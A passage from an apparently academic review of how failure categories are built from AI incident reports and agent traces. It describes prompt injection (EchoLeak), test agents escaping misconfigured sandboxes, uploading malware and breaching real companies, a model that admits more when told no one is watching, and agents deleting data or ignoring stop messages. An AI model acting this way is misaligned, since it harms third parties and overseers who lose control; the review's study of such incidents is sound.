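Ezell and colleagues found that the AIID and the OECD monitor contain none of these key items, because both rely on public reports. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make Copilot reveal confidential data. An investigator can't tell from the public accounts whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These are different failure modes and probably need different repairs.

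The records needed to investigate an incident may also have been deleted or never stored. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. These practices protect privacy but can make it impossible to find the cause of an incident.

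### A registry for agent incidents

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 types of public source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidate records. Merging duplicates left 487. Each has a source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes that the event happened. The curators set aside 52 leads for which they couldn't retrieve a source.

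When the source doesn't establish a fact, the registry's coder marks the field as missing, while a GMF annotator may infer a "potential" cause. The registry's rule leaves more fields empty, but its records are safer for building categories because researchers can see what the source didn't establish.

The registry also separates what part the AI played, how the event came to light, and whether anyone was actually harmed, which incident collections often mix. An agent acted in 380 of the records. In most of the others, the AI was the target of an attack or a person acted on its output. What a record contains depends heavily on how the event came to light.

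| How the event came to light | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or vendor disclosing a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records therefore describe flaws that somebody went looking for. EchoLeak is one of them, and Kumar and colleagues code it as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer. Categories drawn from all 487 records would partly reflect what security researchers like to test. The 92 failures without an attacker, which include Replit's deletion of Lemkin's database, are closer to what an incident analyst usually has in mind.

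A second person checked every record in the registry but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no measure of agreement. A few sources also dominate the registry. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved actual harm. One website supplied 75 of the 336, none of which involved actual harm, and excluding it raises the share to 31%.

Kumar and colleagues also had to exclude some fields, including how much privilege a tool had and whether safeguards worked, because too few sources covered them. In the worked example, the labels "credential allows more than its purpose" and "nothing asks before the act" depended on these facts. A better reporting form helps only if the sources contain the information needed to fill it in.

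### When the analyst cannot ask more questions

A researcher coding incident reports can only choose among finished texts, whose writers chose their questions before the researcher had a theory. Glaser and Strauss could do their theoretical sampling by visiting another ward or going back to a nurse to ask what she had meant.

The code "stop message has no effect" came from Yue's screenshot, and the obvious next step is to find out whether a plain "stop" would have worked. More reports about agents will help only if one of the writers happened to ask a similar question. The analyst could write to Yue or try the command on a copy of OpenClaw, but most people in the databases are harder to reach and most systems are harder to run. A company's engineers may be unwilling to talk, particularly if a lawsuit is likely.

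Omissions in incident reports can make a category look finished when it isn't. If journalists never ask who else had access to the controls, no new report will add that property, and the analyst may conclude that she has reached saturation. Omissions are also hard to interpret. If a story doesn't mention a backup, there may have been none, or the reporter may not have thought to ask.

Kelle's advice to search for counterexamples is hard to follow for the same reason. A counterexample to "the agent lost its instruction" would be a case where the agent disobeyed an instruction that was still in its memory. News stories rarely contain enough detail to show this, but the agent's developer may be able to check.

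### The same events in the press and in the developer's account

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model's task in each test was to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

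In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. The press would probably never have heard about this from the victims, because neither of the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

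The first press accounts differ on what the models did. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. Semafor wrote that a misunderstanding had essentially left the cage open. In *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the OECD also blames the misconfigured test environments. A coder could take "escapes from the test" from Nolan and "test left open" from the other two, and, as with Kiro, the choice of code determines who gets the blame.

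Anthropic supported the second reading in its July post, describing the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew this judgement in a longer assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It attributed the incidents to the open connection and to two faults in the models: "biased reasoning", or reading evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", or pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

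Anthropic's researchers reached this conclusion by stopping the Mythos 5 transcript at chosen points, inserting questions or new evidence, and running the model onward from there, which an outside analyst can't do. Their results support several codes that no July press report could have supported.

| Code | What Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| reads a real system as simulated | Showed each tool output, without its context, to separate copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of outputs to come from real systems; during the incident the model did so in about 1% of its actions |
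| carries on despite signs of reality | Added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the upload | The model noted that the target might be real in about 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acted outside the test about as often |
| reminder of limits wears off | Inserted a message restricting the model to the systems named in its task | The model stopped in 90% of runs when the message came last, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier |
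| admits more in private | Told the model that no operator would read its answer | It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers instead of 13% |

When the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

These experiments come closer to theoretical sampling than anything possible with press stories, but the model's answers were unreliable and changed with the wording of the question. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify the answers, and its staff couldn't check all the classifications by hand.

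Between July and September, Anthropic added new evidence and also changed how it classified facts it had already reported. The July post said that Mythos 5 considered a real upload "NOT okay" and then talked itself into believing that the internet was simulated, and it described the lengths to which the model went to get an email address. Anthropic first classified these facts as a mistake about the environment, then in September as biased reasoning and recklessness. The two later categories did not emerge from these incidents. Anthropic says that it had already described milder forms of both in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. They may still be the right categories, and the experiments are a fair test of them.

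Anthropic sells these models, so it also has an interest in how readers take the assessment, which contains several reassuring findings. Newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The classifiers on a released model would have blocked the three main incidents, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. It also concludes that the incidents are not a new kind of misalignment, but that depends partly on how broadly it defines the existing categories. The assessment's main finding is more credible than these reassurances, because it blames the models more than the July post did, and companies don't usually revise their accounts in that direction to look better.

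An outside analyst can check some of this by coding the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic released. Anthropic also gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation. Some press coverage revised its account less than Anthropic did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reporting on the September assessment, still gave the misconfiguration as the cause.

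### New texts from companies and regulators

More documents of this kind followed another incident in July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the developer's reconstruction. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) comes from three outside researchers who worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. It opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement helps a coder judge whether a missing fact means anything, and news stories rarely include one. The Decoder reports that METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least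 review the investigations.

Legal reporting requirements have so far added little that researchers can read. Under the EU AI Act, companies report serious incidents to authorities that have no mandate to publish the reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, don't require public disclosure either.

If regulators did release the reports, how useful they were for grounded theory would depend on the template. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares several. The European Commission's template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definitive causes to a later report. An analyst could code the answers like any other text, although a company that has between 2 and 15 days to notify the authorities may not know much yet. The OECD's proposed framework offers categories such as human error,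 overreliance and intentional misuse. These are easier to count, but the company would have coded its own incident deductively before any researcher saw it.

The legal definitions would also exclude most of the incidents discussed here from the reports. California's law covers deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model or from someone tampering with or stealing one, harm from catastrophic risks, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. New York's law uses the same definition. The PocketOS deletion would not qualify, and the Mythos 5 upload probably wouldn't either. Published reports under these laws would mainly help with rare and severe failures, which a random sample of press stories is likely to miss.

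## Failure categories built from public incident reports

Despite these gaps, several research teams have built categories from the public collections, mostly by reading and coding the reports by hand. Few started from the reports alone. They usually borrowed the upper level of a taxonomy from earlier work and built the lower level from incidents, so whether the categories "emerged" from the data depends partly on the level.

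### What the analysts brought with them

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), which set out to show the various ways in which AI doesn't work, built its own list of failure categories from incident reports. The researchers filtered more than 800 AIAAIC cases down to 283, from 2012 to 2021, and tagged each with the element or cause that had failed. They met between tagging sessions to merge and regroup the tags. But they decided at the start to look for faults in the product itself and set aside failures of the surrounding infrastructure. Under that rule, a coder reading about PocketOS would record the agent's deletion of a volume and might leave out the hosting company's missing confirmation step.

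Zhan, Sun and Miranda (2023), in *How Does AI Fail Us?*, used a "computationally intensive grounded theory approach". In such methods, software looks for patterns across many texts and researchers interpret the patterns. From 466 incidents reported between 2013 and 2023, they derived six failure modes: artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness and value misalignment. They then linked the modes to the types of task the systems performed and put forward four propositions for future research. Glaser and Strauss intended grounded theory to end in hypotheses, so this result is closer to their aim than a list of categories alone would be.

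It is harder to say how far the six modes came from the reports. "Algorithmic bias" and "value misalignment" were common phrases in debates about AI well before 2023, and anyone studying incidents would have known them. The modes may still be good, but their names are weak evidence that they came from the reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, class the study as content analysis, though they too describe such categories as "emergent".

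Other teams are more open about what they borrowed. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied how companies, regulators and others respond after an AI system causes harm. They describe their coding of 200 AIAAIC incidents as "primarily inductive" but informed by three theories of justice. The actions they list, such as public outcry or a company's statement, came from the incidents. The four headings that group them (acknowledgment, attribution, remedy and reform) draw much more on the theories.

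Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children. They took their main harm categories from earlier taxonomies and largely kept that structure. They added new subcategories when pilot coding turned up cases, such as sexualization and compulsive use, that didn't fit types made for adults. They call the result "neither purely deductive nor purely inductive", which could also describe most taxonomies of AI incidents.

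### Testing a privacy taxonomy on 321 incidents

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, show most clearly how incidents can alter a borrowed taxonomy. To study how AI changes privacy risks, they needed a baseline from before modern AI. They chose legal scholar Daniel Solove's 2006 taxonomy, which has 16 categories, and said they did not intend to redefine privacy.

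AIAAIC had tagged 364 of its 1,049 entries as privacy issues. Two coders read the sources for each and kept 310, and a later check added 11. The first author applied Solove's categories to 132 incidents, revising the definitions in discussion with four colleagues. A second coder learned the codebook, coded the same 132 separately, and settled the differences with the first author. The two then coded 65 new incidents to measure agreement. Kappa was above 0.8 for every category and averaged 0.94. One coder coded the remaining 124 incidents.

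Eleven of the 12 final categories are Solove's, with some changes:

| What happened to Solove's categories | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | interrogation, blackmail, breach of confidentiality, decisional interference | No matching incidents |
| Merged | appropriation, into distortion | Each case of appropriation was also a case of distortion |
| Narrowed | increased accessibility | The incidents mostly concerned releases of data for building AI models |
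| Added | phrenology/physiognomy | Solove had no category for guessing a person's character or sexual orientation from a face or voice |

The new category, with 27 incidents, is good evidence that incident reports don't always fit an existing list. But adding it was also a choice, since Solove's "aggregation", which covers inferences from combined data, nearly fits these incidents. Lee and colleagues kept the two apart because aggregation generally draws on facts, such as what somebody bought, whereas people can't change their faces, which support no sound conclusion about character. Another team might have widened aggregation and reported that Solove's list needed no additions.

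Which categories were dropped depends on when the data was collected. Lee and colleagues copied AIAAIC in August 2023 and expected that AI might later be used for blackmail, so they kept the four dropped categories as possible extensions. The merger is just as provisional, since a single incident with one risk but not the other would undo it.

Besides assigning privacy categories, the two coders judged whether AI had created the risk, exacerbated it or left it much the same. Lee and colleagues write that these three themes "naturally emerged" as the coders discussed the incidents. But they also say their main analytic goal was to find out whether AI exacerbates or creates privacy risks, and coders with that goal were unlikely to find other themes. Researchers sometimes word the goal after finishing the analysis, so the themes may have come first, but a reader can't tell. The paper's main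 result, that AI created or exacerbated the risk in 93% of incidents, depends on these judgements. The coders reached them by discussing each incident together, so the kappa of 0.94 doesn't cover them.

### Twelve ways for people and agents to fail

Wang and colleagues asked what breaks down between an AI agent and the people who use or encounter it. They adapted the procedure of Lee and colleagues but borrowed less, and they documented each step in enough detail to show where the categories came from.

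The team used two collections, AIAAIC and the AIID, which held 2,249 and 1,505 records on 17 June 2026, or 3,754 in total. Many reports about agents don't use the word, so the team searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and "agent" or "bot" in the title. The searches returned 979 records, or 950 after removing 29 duplicates. The team then read the sources and excluded 135 records that were not about an agent, 52 in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between the agent and people. The remaining 695 incidents cover a broad range of "agents", including ChatGPT, Alexa speakers and Tesla's Autopilot.

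Using both collections was worthwhile because they shared few incidents. The 20 AIAAIC records and 16 AIID records with "agent" in the title describe 30 incidents, of which only six (20%) appeared in both. An analyst using only AIAAIC would have missed 10 incidents, and one using only the AIID would have missed 14. The sample is small, but Lee and colleagues found a similar gap when studying privacy incidents. Of 30 relevant AIID incidents they checked, 13 were missing from their AIAAIC set, although it contained similar ones.

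However, the same 20% overlap across all 979 records would have produced about 160 duplicates, not 29. Incidents with "agent" in the title may be unusually well covered, or the search may have found an incident in one collection and missed its copy in the other. Some duplicates may also remain in the data, in which case the counts below include some incidents twice.

Wang and colleagues took the framework for their coding from the human–AI interaction guidelines that Saleema Amershi and others published in 2019. The guidelines have four stages: initially, during interaction, when wrong, and over time. The team merged the first stage into the second because what an agent is and what it can do remain open questions throughout the task.

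Two coders then open-coded 200 randomly chosen incidents. For each, they wrote a short description of what had broken down and assigned it to a stage, then grouped similar descriptions within each stage into candidate modes. The whole team discussed the candidates and revised their definitions. They split a mode if its incidents differed in what the user could have done, and merged modes that described the same breakdown from different positions. After each revision, the two coders recoded the 200 incidents. This process, which is constant comparison in practice, took more than sixteen rounds.

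The table lists the 12 resulting modes. Autonomy is low if the user takes part in each of the agent's contributions and high if the agent works by itself between the points where the user is involved.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 | 0.93 |
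| During interaction | Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 | 0.92 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility | The user can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 | 0.85 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | 0.85 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | The agent does or reaches more than the user asked | 170 | 91 | 0.89 |
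| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 | 0.80 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop | 6 | 54 | 0.91 |
| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 25 | 17 | 0.91 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | The people affected can't get the result undone or corrected | 22 | 20 | 0.79 |
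| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | The agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Over time | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support or judgement | 49 | 5 | 0.81 |

An incident can belong to several modes, and on average each has about 1.6.

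### How much the stages shaped the modes

The coders assigned every incident to a stage before grouping, so they could not easily form a mode that crossed stages. Wang and colleagues observe that three of the modes concern a single ability of the user, which is to limit an action in advance (insufficient control), stop it (intervention or handoff failure) and reverse it (no effective repair). An analyst without the stages might have made these one category with three properties. The category *No working stop*, from the worked example, combines most of the first two modes.

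Boundary violation and overextension of delegated authority are also similar. In both, an agent does more than someone meant to allow. The main difference is that a boundary violation happens within the current task, while overextension happens when permissions carry over into later tasks.

The separation is useful because a designer needs different controls before, during and after an action. But the number of modes, 12, depends partly on the frame. Coding the same 695 incidents under a different frame, such as which part of the system failed, would have produced different modes and probably a different number of them.

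### Agreement between the coders

After the codebook was finalized, the same two coders separately coded 139 incidents. Ten of the 12 kappas were at least 0.8, which is high for this kind of material. Jiao and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, and they treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

Part of the gap probably comes from the coding rules. Jiao and colleagues allowed one failure mode per incident, the one closest to the harm, while Wang and colleagues assigned every mode the sources supported. In one of the child-related incidents, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded a reliability failure and noted that no person had checked the alarm before the police responded. A coder who agreed on these facts but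 chose the missing check as the main failure would have counted as disagreeing.

The high kappas also call for some caution. The two coders had written the codebook, so the figures measure what Halpin calls internal reliability. Several modes are also rare. Limited visibility, for example, applies to 38 of the 695 incidents, so a random sample of 139 would contain only about eight, and changing one or two labels would move kappa noticeably. Wang and colleagues also do not say whether they kept the 139 separate from the 200 incidents they had been recoding. If they drew the 139 at random from the whole corpus, about 40 would have come from those 200.

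The definition of "no timely intervention" also seems not to match how the coders used it. It requires a visible failure that nobody has time to stop. The two main high-autonomy examples are the PocketOS deletion, which Crane discovered afterwards, and an agent tricked into exporting 45,000 customer records, where the log entry appeared only after the data had left. Under this definition, both look more like undetected failures. Yet the coders agreed closely on this mode (kappa = 0.91), so they evidently shared a rule, perhaps that the agent acted too fast or without a checkpoint. Outsiders working from the written definition might well apply it differently.

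### Three saturation checks

Wang and colleagues checked whether their search had missed any kinds of failure by screening, in the same way, a sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had not picked up. They found 23 incidents that belonged in the corpus. All 23 fitted existing modes, so they concluded that the taxonomy was saturated.

The check comes from Lee and colleagues, who looked through 69 AIAAIC entries without the privacy tag. Xiao and colleagues also used a version of it. The last column below is calculated with the earlier formula for finding nothing new in *n* further cases.

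| Study | Further relevant incidents | New categories | Share that could still need one (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 11 | 0 | 24% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 20 | 0 | 14% |
| Wang and colleagues | 23 | 0 | 12% |

So up to about 12% of the incidents that Wang and colleagues missed could need a new mode. If 8.2% of the unsearched records belong in the corpus, as in the sample, they missed about 230 incidents, and 12% of those would be 28. Two of the published modes have only 42 incidents each and one has 38, so those 28 could form a fair-sized mode of their own.

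The check is still useful because it used a random sample, which most claims of saturation lack, and it makes a large gap unlikely. If a fifth of the missed incidents had needed a new mode, the chance of finding none among 23 would be less than 1%. Lowering the upper bound on that share to 5% would take 59 missed incidents, which means screening roughly 720 records, fewer than the 950 the team had already screened.

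The bigger problem is that the team that wrote the modes also decided that the 23 incidents belonged in them. Several modes are also broad. A motivated coder could put many new incidents under boundary violation, which covers an agent that bought eggs instead of pricing them, a chatbot that turned out to know a user's location after denying it, and an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

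The screening rules could also exclude incidents that don't fit the 12 modes. An incident counts only if the failure arose between the agent and people. A coder who knows the modes may decide that an incident matching none of them doesn't meet this rule, and it would then never reach the saturation test. Some of the 23 may also be second copies of incidents already in the corpus, if the search found only one collection's version, and these copies would be certain to fit.

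Kumar and colleagues have a better way of handling incidents that don't fit, although their coding is deductive. They match each record in their registry to a fixed list of agent security risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes such lists, and mark the records that fall outside its scope, so anyone can see what the list failed to cover. Readers would learn more about the 12 modes from a set of incidents marked "none of these" than from a report that there were none.

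### Every mode at low and high autonomy

Wang and colleagues found all 12 modes at both levels of autonomy. In their introduction, they take this to mean that the taxonomy does not need to be replaced as agents are given more to do. In the discussion, they more cautiously call the finding "a property of the taxonomy rather than a claim about agents".

The failure modes can apply to both chatbots and autonomous agents because they describe what a person can't know, see, stop or undo. Whether a false news alert and a deleted database share a failure mode depends on how abstract the categories are. They belong together if the criterion is whether anyone had time to react, but an engineer would probably want two categories.

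The makeup of the corpus also made this result more likely. About 65% of the incidents are low-autonomy, so the 200 incidents used for open coding would have included only about 70 high-autonomy ones. A breakdown found in 2% of high-autonomy incidents would have had a 24% chance of not appearing in those 70. Wang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a corpus with more autonomous agents might have led to different categories.

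The result also depends on a small number of cases. "No timely intervention" has six low-autonomy incidents. One is an Apple notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final, which a coder could have called an undetected error instead. "Dependency" has five high-autonomy incidents, including a Tesla driver who had stopped watching the road after months of using Autopilot. If the coders had assigned these 11 of the more than 1,100 labels differently, each of the two modes would have appeared at only one autonomy level.

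Every failure mode occurs at both autonomy levels, but the differences in frequency are more informative. "No timely intervention" applies to 22% of high-autonomy incidents and 1% of low-autonomy ones, while dependency applies to 2% and 11%, respectively. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common the modes are in actual use, and they note that the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so the contrast is partly between older and newer products. Still, the difference in "no timely intervention" is large and has an obvious mechanism, since an agent that completes many steps alone gives people fewer chances to step in. The coding has only two autonomy levels, so it can't show at what degree of autonomy the change happens. For example, it counts a system as high-autonomy whether the user approves a plan beforehand or sees a summary afterwards.

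### Where the lists coincide

The next table lines up the three main lists. It matches Zhan and colleagues' modes by name, and other readers might match some of them differently.

| What goes wrong | Zhan and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system does its task badly | artifact malfunction; situational unresponsiveness | none | failure goes undetected |
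| Somebody uses the system to harm others | artifact misuse | distortion; exposure | none |
| People have too little notice or control | agency oversight | exclusion | limited visibility; insufficient control; no timely intervention; intervention or handoff failure |
| Something granted for one purpose serves another | none | secondary use | boundary violation; overextension of delegated authority |
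| The system judges or treats people unfairly | algorithmic bias | phrenology/physiognomy | none |
| No close counterpart | value misalignment | surveillance; identification; aggregation; insecurity; disclosure; increased accessibility; intrusion | unclear agent role; unclear provenance; no effective repair; accumulated behavioral drift; dependency |

All three lists include something about missing notice or control. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which sorts AIID incidents into six mechanisms, also includes "failures of human oversight". Secondary use and overextension of delegated authority have the closest definitions. Secondary use is when personal data collected for one purpose is used for another without consent, and overextension of delegated authority is the same problem with permissions. The code "credential allows more than its purpose", from the worked example, is similar.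 Three analyses of largely different incidents thus produced nearly the same idea, which is some evidence that it isn't peculiar to one analyst. But the idea is old in privacy law and computer security, so the analysts may all have known it before they started.

Most of the differences arise because the studies asked different questions. Lee and colleagues classify what can happen to people's privacy, so seven of their categories have no counterpart among types of system failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* likewise distinguishes taxonomies of why an incident occurred from taxonomies of the harm it caused. Richards and colleagues asked a third kind of question, who was harmed. They coded 962 AIID incidents inductively into eight groups, such as users, employees, organisations and nature, which would not be expected to match the other studies' categories.

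Wang and colleagues have no separate failure mode for misuse, because an image generator that makes a fake nude on request has not failed the person who asked for it. They classify attacks by what the people involved could not see or stop, so the export of 45,000 records counts as an intervention problem. CSET first separates intentional from unintentional harm, and would presumably put the same incident under its mechanism "attacks on AI systems". Wang and colleagues classify the image tool that lightened the student's skin as a boundary violation, since she had not asked for that change. Zhan and colleagues would more likely have called it algorithmic bias. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first would lead a developer to limit what the tool may alter, and the second to examine its training data.

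Two of the studies coded the same incident, the 2024 suicide of a 14-year-old boy after months of intense involvement with a chatbot on Character.AI. Wang and colleagues coded it as unhealthy dependency, and Jiao and colleagues as "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". The two teams agree on what happened, though the second label also includes the product's design as a cause. Their agreement is less independent than it looks, because the lawsuit over the death had already alleged an "obsessive attachment" fuelled by the chatbot, and the reports both teams coded may have repeated that claim.

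## Failure categories built from execution traces and bug reports

An analyst can't tell from the public accounts whether Yue's stop messages ever reached the model running OpenClaw. An execution trace, the complete log of what an agent read, wrote and did during a task, would usually show whether they did. Some researchers have applied grounded theory to such traces, and others to bug reports from programmers who build agents. Researchers coding these records have to guess much less about how a failure happened, but they have no fewer decisions to make about categories.

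### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known result, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). A multi-agent system gives several language-model agents different roles in one task. In ChatDev, agents play the chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester of a software company, and write a program by talking to each other.

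Cemri and colleagues used theoretical sampling to pick five frameworks that differ in purpose and organization. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, HyperAgent repairs code, AppWorld does everyday tasks in mock email, music and shopping services, and AG2 is a general toolkit. Six annotators open-coded about 150 traces, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours on the work. That is at least 48 minutes per trace if only one person read each trace, far longer than anyone can usefully spend on a 500-character incident summary.

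In one AppWorld trace, an agent in charge of the phone service worked out the correct format for a username but didn't pass it on. The supervisor agent didn't ask for it, kept trying to log in, and failed the task. Cemri and colleagues call this "information withholding", and point out that information can also go missing because an agent ignores a message or because earlier text drops out of the model's context. Without the trace, a person who saw only the failed login couldn't tell which of these had happened.

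The table gives the 14 modes in brief, with their shares of all the failures found in the April 2025 version.

| Category | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobey task specification | The result breaks a stated requirement | 11.0% |
| System design | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 0.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | Agents redo finished steps | 17.1% |
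| System design | Loss of conversation history | Recent exchanges drop out of context | 3.3% |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognize when to stop | 9.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.3% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 11.7% |
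| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | The work drifts away from its goal | 7.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something another one needs | 1.7% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another one tells it | 0.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent does something other than what it reasoned | 14.0% |
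| Task verification | Premature termination | The work ends before it is complete | 7.8% |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody properly checks the result | 6.8% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but misses the error | 6.7% |

The modes stay close to the traces, but the three headings are more debatable. A single agent can reason one way and act another, so "reasoning–action mismatch" fits oddly in a category about misalignment between agents. Step repetition counts as a design failure because Cemri and colleagues trace it to rigid turn-taking. They also take the fairly even split between the headings (42%, 37% and 21%) as a sign that MAST isn't biased towards particular systems. But moving step repetition to the second heading would change the split to 25%, 54% and 21%, so the evenness is weak evidence about the data.

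Cemri and colleagues also decided what would count as a failure. They deliberately removed inefficiency from the taxonomy to concentrate on correctness, although they found it to be common and sometimes to raise costs tenfold or more. In one AppWorld trace, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs that a single request could have returned. The choice is reasonable and openly stated, but a developer concerned about cost would have built a different list of failures from the same traces.

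### What the agreement figures cover

To test the definitions, three annotators coded five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. Kappa reached 0.88 after three such rounds, which is high, but the annotators had just argued over the definitions. The abstract of the first version says that the taxonomy "emerges iteratively from agreements" among the annotators, which means they negotiated it.

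Cemri and colleagues then gave o1, an OpenAI model, the definitions and some examples so that it could label the remaining traces. Its labels matched 94% of the annotators' labels from the third round, with a kappa of 0.77. If each of five traces was labeled yes or no for each of 14 modes, there were 70 labels. At 94% agreement, a kappa of 0.77 implies that only about 11 of the 70 were yes, assuming that o1 and the annotators used yes about equally often. That is less than one per mode, so the comparison can hardly have tested the rarer modes.

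Cemri and colleagues tested whether MAST transfers to other systems by using new benchmarks and two frameworks that had played no part in its development, OpenManus and Magentic-One. Kappa between the model and human annotators was 0.79, which they took as evidence that the definitions generalize to unseen systems. This is good evidence that people and a model can apply the labels consistently there, but not that the labels cover every failure in the new systems, because both chose from the same 14. If a trace contained a failure that fit none of the labels, two coders who each answered "no" 14 times would agree perfectly. A "none of these" option would have tested for such failures. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that the list is exhaustive.

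### How the names and shares changed

The taxonomy has had 14 modes since its first version in March 2025, when it was called MASFT, but its headings have changed. The first was "specification and system design failures" in March, "specification issues" in April and "system design issues" in the latest version. The latest wording suggests a fault by the people who built the framework rather than by someone who wrote a poor prompt. The third heading was shortened from "task verification and termination" to "task verification", although it still includes premature termination.

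The shares changed too as the collection grew from just over 200 traces to 1,642. System design went from 42% to 44%, inter-agent misalignment from 37% to 32%, and task verification from 21% to 24%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites the larger collection but attributes 79% of failures to specification and coordination, which matches the April figure. It also describes failure rates of 41% to 87% as "in production", although Cemri and colleagues measured them on benchmarks. *Maat* (2026), which describes software for checking the work of agent teams, leaves out the frequencies of individual modes because they differ between revisions.

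The shares in any version can't serve as general rates because they depend heavily on the mix of systems. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with two open models and counted the failure modes in 400 traces. With Qwen2.5-Coder, agents failed to recognize when to stop in 94 ChatDev traces but only three MetaGPT traces. Conversation resets occurred in 50 ChatDev traces with CodeLlama and two with Qwen. Four of the 14 modes never occurred when MetaGPT ran with Qwen, so an analyst with only those traces would have reached saturation at ten modes.

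### Testing a cause by changing the system

Researchers who can rerun a system can test their explanation of a failure. When Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard daily Wordle game, it produced one with a small fixed list of words. The request may have been too vague, so they tried again and explicitly ruled out a fixed word bank. ChatDev still used one and introduced new errors. Cemri and colleagues concluded that the failure came from how the system interprets specifications, though a weakness in the underlying model would also explain it.

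Cemri and colleagues then changed the system while keeping the model the same. Clearer roles raised ChatDev's success on 32 programming tasks from 25% to 34%, and a new arrangement, in which work continued until one agent confirmed that the reviews were satisfied, raised it to 41%. They present these gains as a sign that many failures come from system design rather than the model, but the gains amount to only three and five more programs. In a larger test with AG2, which used 200 mathematics exercises and six repetitions, reorganizing the agents helped significantly with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4. So the design matters, but how much seems to depend on the model.

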